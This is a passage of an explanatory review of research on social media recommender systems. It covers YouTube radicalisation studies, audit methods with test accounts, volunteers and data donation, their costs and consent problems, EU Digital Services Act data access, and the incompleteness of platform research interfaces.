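The two studies agree quite closely that YouTube recommended more of what an account already watched. The audit's trained accounts got more videos from their own side. When participants in the user panel watched an alternative video, 47.9% of the recommendations beside it led to other alternative videos, and the figure for extremist videos was 41.1%. YouTube therefore gave people who already watched these channels plenty of opportunity to continue. Recommendations to either kind of video were very rare beside mainstream news and other videos, which made up about 97% of views.

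### The amplification paradox

In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) asked why an algorithm that favours extreme content would not drive people's consumption of it. They built a small simulated platform to see whether the same software could produce both the audit and the user-panel findings.

The simulation has 600 users, arranged in a line from left to right, and 600 items on five topics: far left (75 items), left (125), centre (200), right (125) and far right (75). Each user assigns every item a utility, a number for how much they value it. Centrist items appeal to many users, while far-right items appeal strongly to a few at one end of the line.

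The recommender system knows nothing about politics. It finds the ten users whose histories are most similar to user $i$'s and scores item $j$ by how many of them have consumed it, giving more weight to closer matches:

$$\hat{s}_{ij}=\frac{\sum_{k}\cos(i,k)\,s_{kj}}{\sum_{k}\cos(i,k)}$$

Here $k$ runs over the ten similar users, $\cos(i,k)$ measures how similar the histories of users $i$ and $k$ are, and $s_{kj}$ is 1 if user $k$ has consumed item $j$ and 0 if not. With just two similar users, whose similarities are 0.8 and 0.4, an item that only the closer one has consumed would score $0.8/1.2$, or 0.67. This method is called collaborative filtering. At each step, the system offers 20 items that the user hasn't consumed.

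The researchers first let all the users choose by taste about 60 times each, so that the system had histories to learn from. Then they picked a random user, replaced that user's history with a single item, and watched what happened over 20 steps.

In the first simulation, users picked at random from the system's recommendations, much as a test account does. For those who started with one far-right item, about 13% of recommendations were far-right at the first step, close to the far-right share of the catalogue (75 of 600 items, or 12.5%). This rose to about 17% by the twentieth step. Users who started elsewhere also drifted towards both extremes. A likely reason is that fans of a small topic have all consumed many of the same few items, so their histories are very similar. A user who picks two or three of those items may therefore gain many of these fans as neighbours.

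In the second simulation, users started with an item from their favourite topic and then picked items in proportion to utility. The drift disappeared. Users who started in the centre rarely received far-left or far-right recommendations and rarely chose them. Even those who started on the far right did not get substantially more far-right content than the random pickers had.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also propose a different baseline for amplification. Most of the studies of X compared a ranked feed with a chronological one. Here the baseline is what the user would choose from the entire catalogue without any recommendations, which they call relative utility:

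$$r_{iq}=\frac{\sum_{j\in q}m_{ij}}{\sum_{j\in C}m_{ij}}$$

The system amplifies a topic for a user if the topic's share of what the user consumes is greater than its share of the total utility the user would get from the whole catalogue. Suppose far-right items account for 40% of one user's total utility and 1% of another's. If they make up 30% of what the first user consumes and 3% of what the second consumes, the system has reduced their share for the first user and tripled it for the second. By this measure, the simulated system reduced the extreme topics on average.

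The definition is useful because it separates giving people what they want from pushing something on them. But it treats whatever people want as neutral. A regulator who worries that YouTube is supplying white nationalists with white nationalist videos will still worry even if those viewers wanted more of them.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call their model a possible explanation and compare it to an existence proof, meaning that it shows one reasonable set of numbers that produces both findings. They did not test other settings, and the simulation is not evidence about YouTube itself. Its users have fixed tastes, so none of them could be radicalised. The model can explain why people ignore extreme recommendations, but it cannot show whether the recommendations change the people who accept them.

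Their advice to auditors is more widely useful. They argue that auditing an effect that builds up over many interactions, such as a rabbit hole, has limited value unless the audit models how people choose. Morosini and colleagues partly did this on X by having a language model choose as an invented person might. Auditors could also copy the choices of real people.

### Bots that start as real people

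In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used records from a Nielsen panel, which logged the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. They objected that audits such as the one by Haroon and colleagues give accounts a far higher concentration of extreme videos than any real person watches. Panels record what people clicked, but not what they would have watched if they had relied on recommendations.

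The experiment uses a sequence of 120 videos that one person watched. Four bots, each logged in to its own Google account, play the first 60 in the same order, which makes them like the twin accounts in other audits. After that, the control bot plays the person's next 60 videos. The second bot always plays the video at the top of the sidebar, the third a random one from the first 30 in the sidebar, and the fourth a random one from the first 15 on the homepage.

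Every video has a partisan score that depends on its channel, with higher scores further to the right. The researchers define the person's preference as

$$\hat{y}_{\text{pref}}=y_{\text{cont}}-y_{\text{alg}}$$

where $y_{\text{cont}}$ is the score of what the control bot watches and $y_{\text{alg}}$ is the score of what a bot that follows recommendations watches. If the control bot's videos average 0.15 and the other bot's average 0.05, the difference of 0.10 counts as the person's preference for more right-wing videos than YouTube was recommending. A negative result for a right-wing viewer would mean that YouTube was pushing further right than the viewer went.

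The team ran the bots in early 2023 on 125 histories, which it calls focal users. Thirty-two came from people who watched almost only centrist news, and 93 came from heavy consumers of far-right videos, with 35 in the low group, 41 in the medium group and 17 in the high group. Such far-right histories made up only about 1% of the total, so the team used all it had in the medium and high groups. It had only 90 far-right viewers, so a few people must appear more than once. Each history went through the procedure two or three times.

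For the centrist histories, it made little difference who chose the videos. For the far-right histories, all three bots that relied on recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the control's. The estimated baseline gap was 0.029 for the top of the sidebar, 0.016 for the rest of the sidebar and 0.047 for the homepage. These gaps are moderate, given that partisan scores have a standard deviation of 0.08. They are regression intercepts, not averages. Each far-right video among a person's first 60 widened the gap by another 0.002 to 0.003, so thirty such videos would widen it by roughly one standard deviation. The gap did not change as the bots followed more recommendations.

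In an earlier panel study, people who watched several far-right videos in quick succession went on to watch more. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested whether YouTube was overreacting to such bursts. Bots that watched the same burst as a real person and then relied on recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the person did. The researchers conclude that a burst reflects a change in what the person wants. Because subscriptions were important in the work by Chen and colleagues, Hosseinmardi and colleagues also had the bots with the 17 most far-right histories subscribe to the matching person's three favourite channels. The results were very similar.

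A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Bots played 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's history. Within about 30 videos of the switch, their sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist's. The homepage also moved to the centre on average, but still contained a few far-right videos after 90. When the bots started with 120 far-right videos instead of 30, the sidebar adjusted just as fast, but the homepage took longer.

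The sidebar probably changed quickly because its recommendations depend more on the video that someone is currently watching, according to a summary from the University of Pennsylvania. Since the list relies mainly on that video, earlier viewing has little effect on it. The result is still useful to someone who wants to stop watching far-right videos on YouTube, but the bots had an advantage over that person. They were programmed to play 90 centrist videos in a row, however many far-right videos appeared alongside.

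### What counts as preference

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are the main influence on what they watch, and that recommendations have, if anything, a moderating effect. The experiment supports the narrower claim that if far-right viewers in 2022 had let YouTube choose their next 60 videos, those videos would on average have been milder than the ones they would have picked themselves.

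The control bot replays what a person watched on YouTube while YouTube was recommending videos to them, so it doesn't show what they would have watched without recommendations. Some of those 60 videos were presumably recommendations that the person accepted. The person's earlier history matters even more. If someone first found a far-right channel in 2018 because YouTube suggested it, and has visited it daily ever since, the subtraction would count all of those visits as preference. Chen and colleagues similarly note that their participants' resentment may have led them to the videos or may partly have come from them.

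Random choice also understates how much a recommendation list can help someone who is looking for a particular kind of video. If a sidebar has 24 moderate videos and six far-right ones, a bot that picks at random will choose a far-right video 20% of the time. A committed viewer might do so 60% of the time, and the experiment would count the extra 40 percentage points as preference. That describes the choice fairly, but YouTube put all six far-right videos on the list, and the experiment doesn't show whether the viewer would have found them otherwise.

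An average can also hide harm to a few people. If recommendations made 950 people out of 1,000 more moderate by 0.02 each and pushed the other 50 to the right by 0.10, the average would still move towards the centre by 0.014. Such a group could easily exist, because the make-up of a person's history and the number of steps explained only 3% to 7% of the variation in the gap.

The rabbit-hole story is mainly about moderates who become extreme, but the experiment had only 32 centrist histories. If YouTube drew in one centrist in 100, a sample of 32 would have about a 28% chance ($1-0.99^{32}$) of including even one of them. The researchers had good reason to concentrate on the far right, since earlier audits had provided little evidence about real far-right viewers. But their data are much better at showing what YouTube does with viewers who are already on the far right than whether it draws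 moderates there.

The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. They halved the time the person had spent on each video and between videos, and never watched for more than 10 minutes or paused for more than 20. The Nielsen panel, like the participants in the 2020 study, used desktop computers, so neither study would show whether YouTube's phone app behaves differently or people use it differently.

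### Later tests

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) later measured changes in people's attitudes directly. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, they built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with almost 9,000 people. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. For some people, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video, and for others the split was even. The slanted version changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their opinions. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos and again found no substantial effect. The sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and the researchers say they can't rule out effects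 that take longer or occur only in small, vulnerable groups.

Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) looked for such a group in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, asking how far they would support illegal or violent action on issues such as abortion and immigration, and obtained their YouTube histories for the year in between. They classed 158 people, or 14.4%, as having become more extreme because their change was more than one standard deviation above the average. About 16% of any bell-shaped distribution lies beyond that point, so the 14.4% isn't an estimate of how many Americans were radicalised.

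Only 52 of the 158 had watched enough YouTube to analyse. The videos they watched contained 13% more grievance language and 6.8% more anger language than those watched by 286 people whose views had stayed stable. The researchers tested these differences by drawing many thousands of videos from the viewing histories and treating them as independent, which makes almost any gap statistically significant. The test doesn't show that another 52 people would differ in the same way. The histories also contain no recommendations, so they don't show whether YouTube suggested the angry videos or these people went looking for them.

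*Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) combined real histories with fixed behaviour in another way. According to Liu, Hu and colleagues' description of an earlier version, participants logged in to their own YouTube accounts, opened a video the researchers had chosen, and followed instructions about which recommendation to click for more than 20 steps. The recommendations were therefore based on participants' own histories, but participants could not choose among them. An earlier version circulated in 2022, so the data are probably no newer than those in the original dispute.

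Brown and colleagues conclude that YouTube users are in mild political echo chambers, mainly because of their own behaviour. They also find that the algorithm favours videos similar to the one being watched, which produces what they call content rabbit holes. Someone who opens a video about repairing guitars will get recommendations for more guitar-repair videos. For most people this has nothing to do with extremism, but someone who opens a white-nationalist video will likewise get recommendations for more white-nationalist videos. This is consistent with the recommendations Chen and colleagues saw beside extremist videos in 2020.

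## What does each approach cost, what permission does it need, and whom does it miss?

Haroon and colleagues ran about 100,000 test accounts on YouTube, while Chen and colleagues studied 1,181 real viewers. Much of this difference in sample size is due to cost and consent.

The table compares the main approaches for researchers outside a platform. The last row covers research interfaces, which let approved researchers search a platform's public posts. Researchers who study real users rely on these interfaces, and so do auditors.

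| Approach | Money and time | Skills | Platform's cooperation | Consent | People and places covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Months of development, then little per account | Programming, with repairs whenever the site changes | None, but terms of service usually forbid them | No account holder to ask | Any age, place or interest that researchers can imitate, but no real behaviour |
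| Browser extension | High development and running costs, plus recruitment | Programming and data security | None, but the platform may object | Every volunteer | Mostly desktop users willing to be recorded |
| Donated export files | Small payments, many refusals, waits for files | Survey work and data processing | A working export | Every donor, though other people appear in the files | Phones and computers, but only what the platform includes |
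| Experiment with real users | Payments and weeks of follow-up | Experimental design and statistics | None for switching an existing setting, essential for a test inside the platform | Every participant | Mostly regular users who join panels |
| Surveys and interviews | Low per survey answer, hours per interview | Questionnaire design or interviewing | None | Every participant, and usually parents for children | Anyone researchers can reach, but only what people notice and remember |
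| Research interface | Weeks or months of waiting for approval | Programming | Approval and continued service | The platform's rules decide which posts count as public | Public posts on a few large platforms, but nobody's feed |

### Where the money goes

Staff time can cost more than payments to participants. Mosnar and colleagues needed about nine person-months to get their repeat of a TikTok audit running. Assuming a researcher costs €6,000 a month, that is €54,000. The German study of data donation paid its 297 first-round donors at most about €4,200 in total, based on the rates it offered. Gauthier and colleagues offered each participant in their experiment on X $2.50, which comes to about $12,400 for the 4,965 people who finished.

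Studying real users also involves larger costs than those payments. The experiment on X depended on a panel that YouGov had already recruited, and the German researchers had to invite about eight people for every donor. Both approaches also need people to label content. Students labelled the languages of 10,741 videos by hand for the Kyrgyz YouTube study, which would take about 180 hours at a minute per video.

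Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, commissioned Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence, a company that grew out of Oxford University, to compare methods. *Evaluating recommender systems* (Howard, Neudert and colleagues, 2023) scored each method from 1 (low) to 10 (high), using expert interviews and earlier research. "Resources" means the staff, equipment and data an organisation needs before it can start, and "cost" means the expense of each further use.

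| Method | Insight | Resources | Cost | Validity | Ease of standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment inside the platform | 9 | 4 | 8.5 | 9 | 2 |
| Experiment outside it, such as with a browser extension | 5 | 8 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 2 |
| Asking users at intervals what they have just seen | 7 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| User survey | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Diary study | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Test accounts | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

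Howard and colleagues found that, across all the methods they scored, those giving more insight generally needed more resources. They concluded that no approach offers high insight for few resources, though by their scores, experiments inside the platform come close. A platform already has the users, data and software for these experiments, but independent researchers can run them only with its cooperation.

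The scores are the research team's judgements, made mainly to advise platforms, and the team warns against drawing strong conclusions from any single number. Test accounts score low on validity partly because the report treats them as simulations, which may not match real behaviour. This possible mismatch matters for estimating what the public sees, but much less for testing whether an account's stated age changes its feed, so a single score can't reflect both uses.

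Browser extensions are expensive because researchers have to develop them and keep them working across browsers and sites. But an organisation with a large following can use them to collect a lot of data. Mozilla's 22,722 volunteers supplied records of 567,880,195 recommended videos, or about 25,000 each. Few university teams have an existing community of browser users to recruit from.

### Breaking the rules of a website

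Most large platforms forbid automated accounts, scraping (collecting pages with software) or both. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) report in *Platforms' Research API Data Access* that TikTok's terms limit researchers to its official tools, and that Meta also bans automated collection outside its own service. Their study used test accounts to check whether those official tools were complete. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the platforms' terms, but argue that nobody could discover what the tools leave out by using only the tools.

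Researchers in the United States once feared that breaking a website's terms of service might be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes people who exceed their authorised access to a computer. Christian Sandvig, lead author of the 2014 paper that proposed auditing internet platforms, and several others challenged the law because some of them wanted to test job sites for discrimination with invented profiles. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington held that violating a public website's terms of service does not by itself violate the act. The planned research was therefore not a crime under that law, so the court dismissed the case without deciding whether the constitution's free-speech clause protects the research.

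The ruling removes much of the criminal risk, but it came from a trial court, whose decisions don't bind other courts. Platforms can still ban test accounts or sue for breach of contract. Bans alone can stop an audit, as they did for Mosnar and colleagues in Italy.

A platform may refuse permission for a study even when volunteers have consented to it. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin, studied Instagram with a browser extension that about 1,500 volunteers had installed. In 2021, Facebook, which owned Instagram, told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its terms and collected data about people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch rejected both complaints but ended the project that July and deleted its data, because it felt it could not risk a legal fight with such a large company. Facebook denied having threatened to sue.

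### Consent from people who are not in the study

Facebook's second objection points to a real difficulty with user-side studies. Suppose Ines, the nurse from the first section, donates her Instagram archive. It may contain her brother's name, messages he sent her and comments her colleagues wrote, and she can't consent to sharing these on their behalf.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, researchers can sometimes use data about people named in a file without their consent if they have another legal ground, such as a task in the public interest. They may also be excused from informing each person if that would take disproportionate effort. In return, they have to protect the data and collect no more than they need. The rules are stricter for information about health, religion, sexual orientation or political opinions, all of which a social media archive can reveal.

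The simplest protection is to remove other people's data before it reaches the researchers. Some donation tools, such as Port, can do this on the donor's own device. But researchers then lose some of the context. If the tool deletes every friend's name and message, they can no longer tell whether Ines watched a political video because the app recommended it or because her brother sent it.

Test accounts avoid much, but not all, of this problem. Bekavac and Mayer write that their method collects no data from real individuals. That is true of the account holders, who are fictitious, but the posts came from real people. The researchers decided not to publish their dataset because it contained personal and politically sensitive material, and they share it only with approved researchers.

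### What Europe's platform law allows

Researchers have needed such workarounds more since platforms closed their older data services. Boutopoulou notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026) that X ended free access for academics in 2023. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, in 2024.

The EU's Digital Services Act has since made some data access mandatory. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month, or about 45 million people. According to Peers's legal summary, *Digital Services Act* (2026), these companies' main duties include giving researchers data, paying for independent audits, and assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or children. They must also offer a version of their recommender system that doesn't use profiling, which auditors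 can use for comparison. In August 2026, the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of covered services.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data. Bruns (2026) explains them in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social-science institute.

Paragraph 12 covers public data, such as posts that anyone can see. Researchers apply directly to each platform, which has its own procedure and its own definition of "public". Bekavac and Mayer describe unexplained refusals and delays of weeks or months. Some platforms also reject projects that they think are not exclusively about systemic risks in the EU, and some demand to see drafts before publication.

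Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, which could include the results of a platform's own experiments or the interests it has inferred about its users. Neither test accounts nor volunteers can fully reveal this information. A national regulator decides requests for this data, and for most of the large platforms that is Ireland's regulator. Applicants must belong to an academic institution, inside or outside the EU, and have no commercial interest in the work. They must show that they can't get the data elsewhere, that they will store it securely, and that they have assessed the risks to the people it describes. Each platform in a study requires a separate application.

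According to Bruns, regulators had not approved any requests by mid-September 2026, nearly a year after this second route opened. Many applications under Article 40 had failed or were still under review. Non-public data is a promising source for future studies, but researchers planning one in late 2026 cannot count on getting it.

The Commission has begun to enforce the access rules. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for obstructing researchers and for breaches involving its paid checkmarks and its archive of advertisements. It has also preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta broke the rules on public data, citing burdensome procedures and incomplete data. A final decision against either company could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but the company can avoid that by making binding promises to change.

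### Audits that platforms commission themselves

The annual audits that the Digital Services Act requires are a different activity from the algorithm audits in earlier sections. A platform hires a professional auditor, often one of the large accountancy firms, to check whether it complies with the law. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined four reports from the first round, published in late 2024. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

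The firms followed a standard that developed from financial auditing. Auditors read documents, interview managers, inspect settings and watch procedures at a particular moment. This method suits a company's accounts better than a recommender system that keeps adapting to its users.

The auditors interpreted the same legal duties differently. One duty is to let users change how a platform's recommender system works. For YouTube, EY reported comparing recommendations before and after it changed the settings. For Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the option existed and was easy to find, which doesn't show that choosing it changes the feed. KPMG reported that it couldn't get enough evidence to tell whether TikTok's options had worked throughout the year.

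A platform may not show a user advertisements based on profiling if it is reasonably certain that the user is under 18. For Meta, EY accepted users' stated ages as the test. For YouTube, EY reported checking that the platform sorted minors from adults accurately, but the public report gives neither the method nor an error rate.

Solarova and colleagues point out that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted they lacked evidence, while auditors passed other platforms on points that seem just as hard to verify. That is a worrying incentive, because an auditor who tests less thoroughly may find fewer reasons for doubt. But with only two firms and four reports, the pattern may just reflect KPMG's habits. The review also had to rely on the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes could describe more detailed testing.

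Their remedy is to add algorithm audits with test accounts, which they develop themselves. This would address the worst gap, since test accounts can record whether a setting changes a feed over several weeks. But the results depend heavily on the audit's design, as their own example shows. They suggest comparing minors' accounts with adults' and concluding that a platform profiles minors unless the minors' accounts receive significantly fewer personalised advertisements. Small audits seldom find significant differences, so under this rule the least thorough audits would fail the most platforms. A platform that showed no personalised advertisements to anyone would also fail. It would be better to set a maximum acceptable level for minors in advance and use enough accounts to test whether a platform exceeds it.

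Auditors sometimes rule against the companies that pay them. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI Consulting found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had argued that checking every visitor's age would push people towards less safe sites. But an outsider can easily see whether a site checks ages. The 2024 reports were weakest on what a recommender system does once a user is on the site. Not all of the 2026 documents were public by the start of December, so it is too early to judge whether this year's auditors tested recommender systems more thoroughly.

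### What the research interfaces leave out

The research interfaces that platforms offer under Article 40 may cost less to use than test accounts or volunteers, but Bekavac and Mayer found that they are incomplete. They ran one test account on Instagram's Explore feed before the 2024 US election and one on TikTok's main feed before the 2025 German election. The accounts recorded more than 4,000 posts in all. When the researchers looked for the same posts through the official interfaces, they could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram ones.

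The two gaps have different explanations, and neither figure reliably indicates what the interfaces return now. The Instagram figure matches an old rule that gave researchers full data only on accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Those accounts had produced 50.65% of the posts in the feed. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. By follower count alone, 97.5% of the same posts would now qualify.

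On TikTok, most of the missing posts were probably no longer online. When the researchers checked on 4 March 2025, 76.7% of the posts were still online, almost the same share as the interface returned between March and June. The interface may therefore have returned nearly all the posts that were still online.

The loss still matters because political posts disappeared more often than others. Only 54% of the posts classed as political were still online on 4 March, compared with 79% of the rest. Many of the lost posts had reached large audiences, at least 7% of them with more than a million plays. A researcher who starts work a few weeks after an election could miss nearly half of this political material, whereas a test account or an extension records it as it appears. The gap may differ for political posts in general, because the TikTok account used a language model to look for videos supporting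 one party, the far-right Alternative for Germany.

Neither interface ever includes livestreams or Instagram-style stories, which vanish after a day. TikTok also leaves out posts by creators under 18. Those posts made up only 0.64% of this account's feed, but the share could be much larger in a teenager's feed.

The interfaces also omit much of the information attached to each post. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 pieces of data, and Meta's interface supplied 100 of them. One post can't establish a rate for all of Instagram. The researchers had only the missing items' names to go by, but these suggested that the items recorded whether Meta had detected AI-generated content or restricted sharing. If so, researchers can't use the interface to see when Meta has limited a post.

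Platforms also limit how much data researchers can collect and what they can keep. Meta lets researchers collect 500,000 comments a week, but one post in the test account's feed had about 3.2 million, which would take more than six weeks to download. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything no longer available. If an election post disappears in March, a researcher who downloaded it in February has to delete it, and nobody can later check the original analysis.

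### YouTube's forgetful search

YouTube's search interface is older and more widely used, and two studies in 2025 found it unreliable. For *Forgetful by Design?*, Rieder, Padilla and Coromina (2025) ran eleven searches every week for six months, on subjects such as obesity, Eurovision and the war in Ukraine. The number of videos they could find from a given period dropped sharply within 20 to 60 days of publication, even though the videos were still on YouTube.

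Efstratiou (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, repeated identical searches every five days for 12 weeks. The searches covered past events such as Brexit and the 2014 World Cup, so the results should hardly have changed. For some topics, the Jaccard index between the first and later sets of videos fell to about 0.3. At that value, two sets of the same size share about 46% of their videos. Deletions couldn't explain the change, since videos missing from earlier searches turned up in later ones. YouTube's limit of 500 results couldn't explain it either, because no single search returned more than 31.

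Search also uses up a researcher's allowance quickly. A new user of the interface can make 100 searches a day. Efstratiou needed 4,032 for each round, which would take about 40 days at that rate, although YouTube gives approved researchers a larger allowance.

These faults matter to auditors who need to know what a platform could have recommended. Figeac and colleagues, for example, couldn't rule out that the French politicians YouTube recommended most had simply uploaded more videos. A search for every video about the 2022 French election wouldn't settle this now, because it would return an incomplete and shifting selection. Counting uploads from a fixed list of politicians' channels could work better, since Efstratiou found that requests for a specific channel or video by its identifier were more reliable. Looking up the videos in donated watch histories should also be more reliable, because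 the histories already contain links to them.

Even a perfect research interface would return data about posts rather than the feeds individual users see. It could show that a video existed and how many people had watched it, but not whether the app had shown it to Ines. YouTube's interface once listed related videos, which gave a rough idea of its recommendations, but the company removed that feature in 2023.

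### The countries and platforms that researchers study

In *WEIRD Audits?*, a review of published algorithm audits, Urman, Makhortykh and Hannák found that research focused heavily on Western countries, especially the United States, and relied disproportionately on data in English. WEIRD is psychologists' acronym for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

Researchers can make a test account appear to be almost anywhere, so technical limits don't fully explain this. Language is probably part of the reason, because software for classifying text and speech works best in widely used languages. Researchers also need to know what would count as a harm in a particular place, as the Kyrgyz YouTube team discovered when it tried its audit in Algeria.

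The EU's Digital Services Act may add to the imbalance. A researcher in Bishkek can apply for data under Article 40, but only to study risks in the EU. The law also gives researchers no right to data from services with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Yet smaller sites can matter a great deal. Gab and 4chan, for example, led people to extremist videos on YouTube.

Weller notes that, among the services the law covers, researchers have concentrated on social platforms and know much less about the risks of search engines, even as those add AI features. ChatGPT is on the list as a search engine, so researchers have a legal basis to request data on it as well.

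### Phones, children and the heaviest users

Browser extensions miss phone use, so researchers who study real users need donated files or screen capture to cover it. Auditors have often relied on websites, which are easier to automate, but their results may not apply to the app. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2023 comparison in which TikTok's website received 186 pieces of data about a video and its Android app received 845. This doesn't prove that the app recommends different videos, but it does show that the app and website are different products. Kaplan and colleagues' cloning method works in TikTok's app, but it requires far more technical skill than automating a web browser.

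Test accounts let researchers avoid recruiting children, as in the TikTok audit of advertising to minors, but they can't show how children respond to a platform's changes. Boutopoulou gives the example of Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers as part of a legal settlement that still needed a court's approval. Researchers could use a test account registered as a 15-year-old to check whether the limits switch on, but they would need data from real teenagers to learn whether teenagers sleep more, move to another app or lie about their age.

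Rare heavy users are the hardest group to reach by recruiting volunteers. In the panel study by Chen and colleagues, 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist YouTube channels. To find 100 such people, researchers would need a sample of about 16,700. If 30% of those surveyed installed the extension, as in that study, they would have to survey about 56,000 people. The number needed would probably be higher, because the people most likely to watch these channels were less willing to install it.

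Setting up 100 test accounts to watch extremist videos all day would cost much less than studying real users. Researchers would learn what YouTube recommends to such accounts, but not how many people watch this way or what first brought them to the videos. Only YouTube's own logs cover all of these viewers, and outside researchers would have to request those logs as non-public data under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act.
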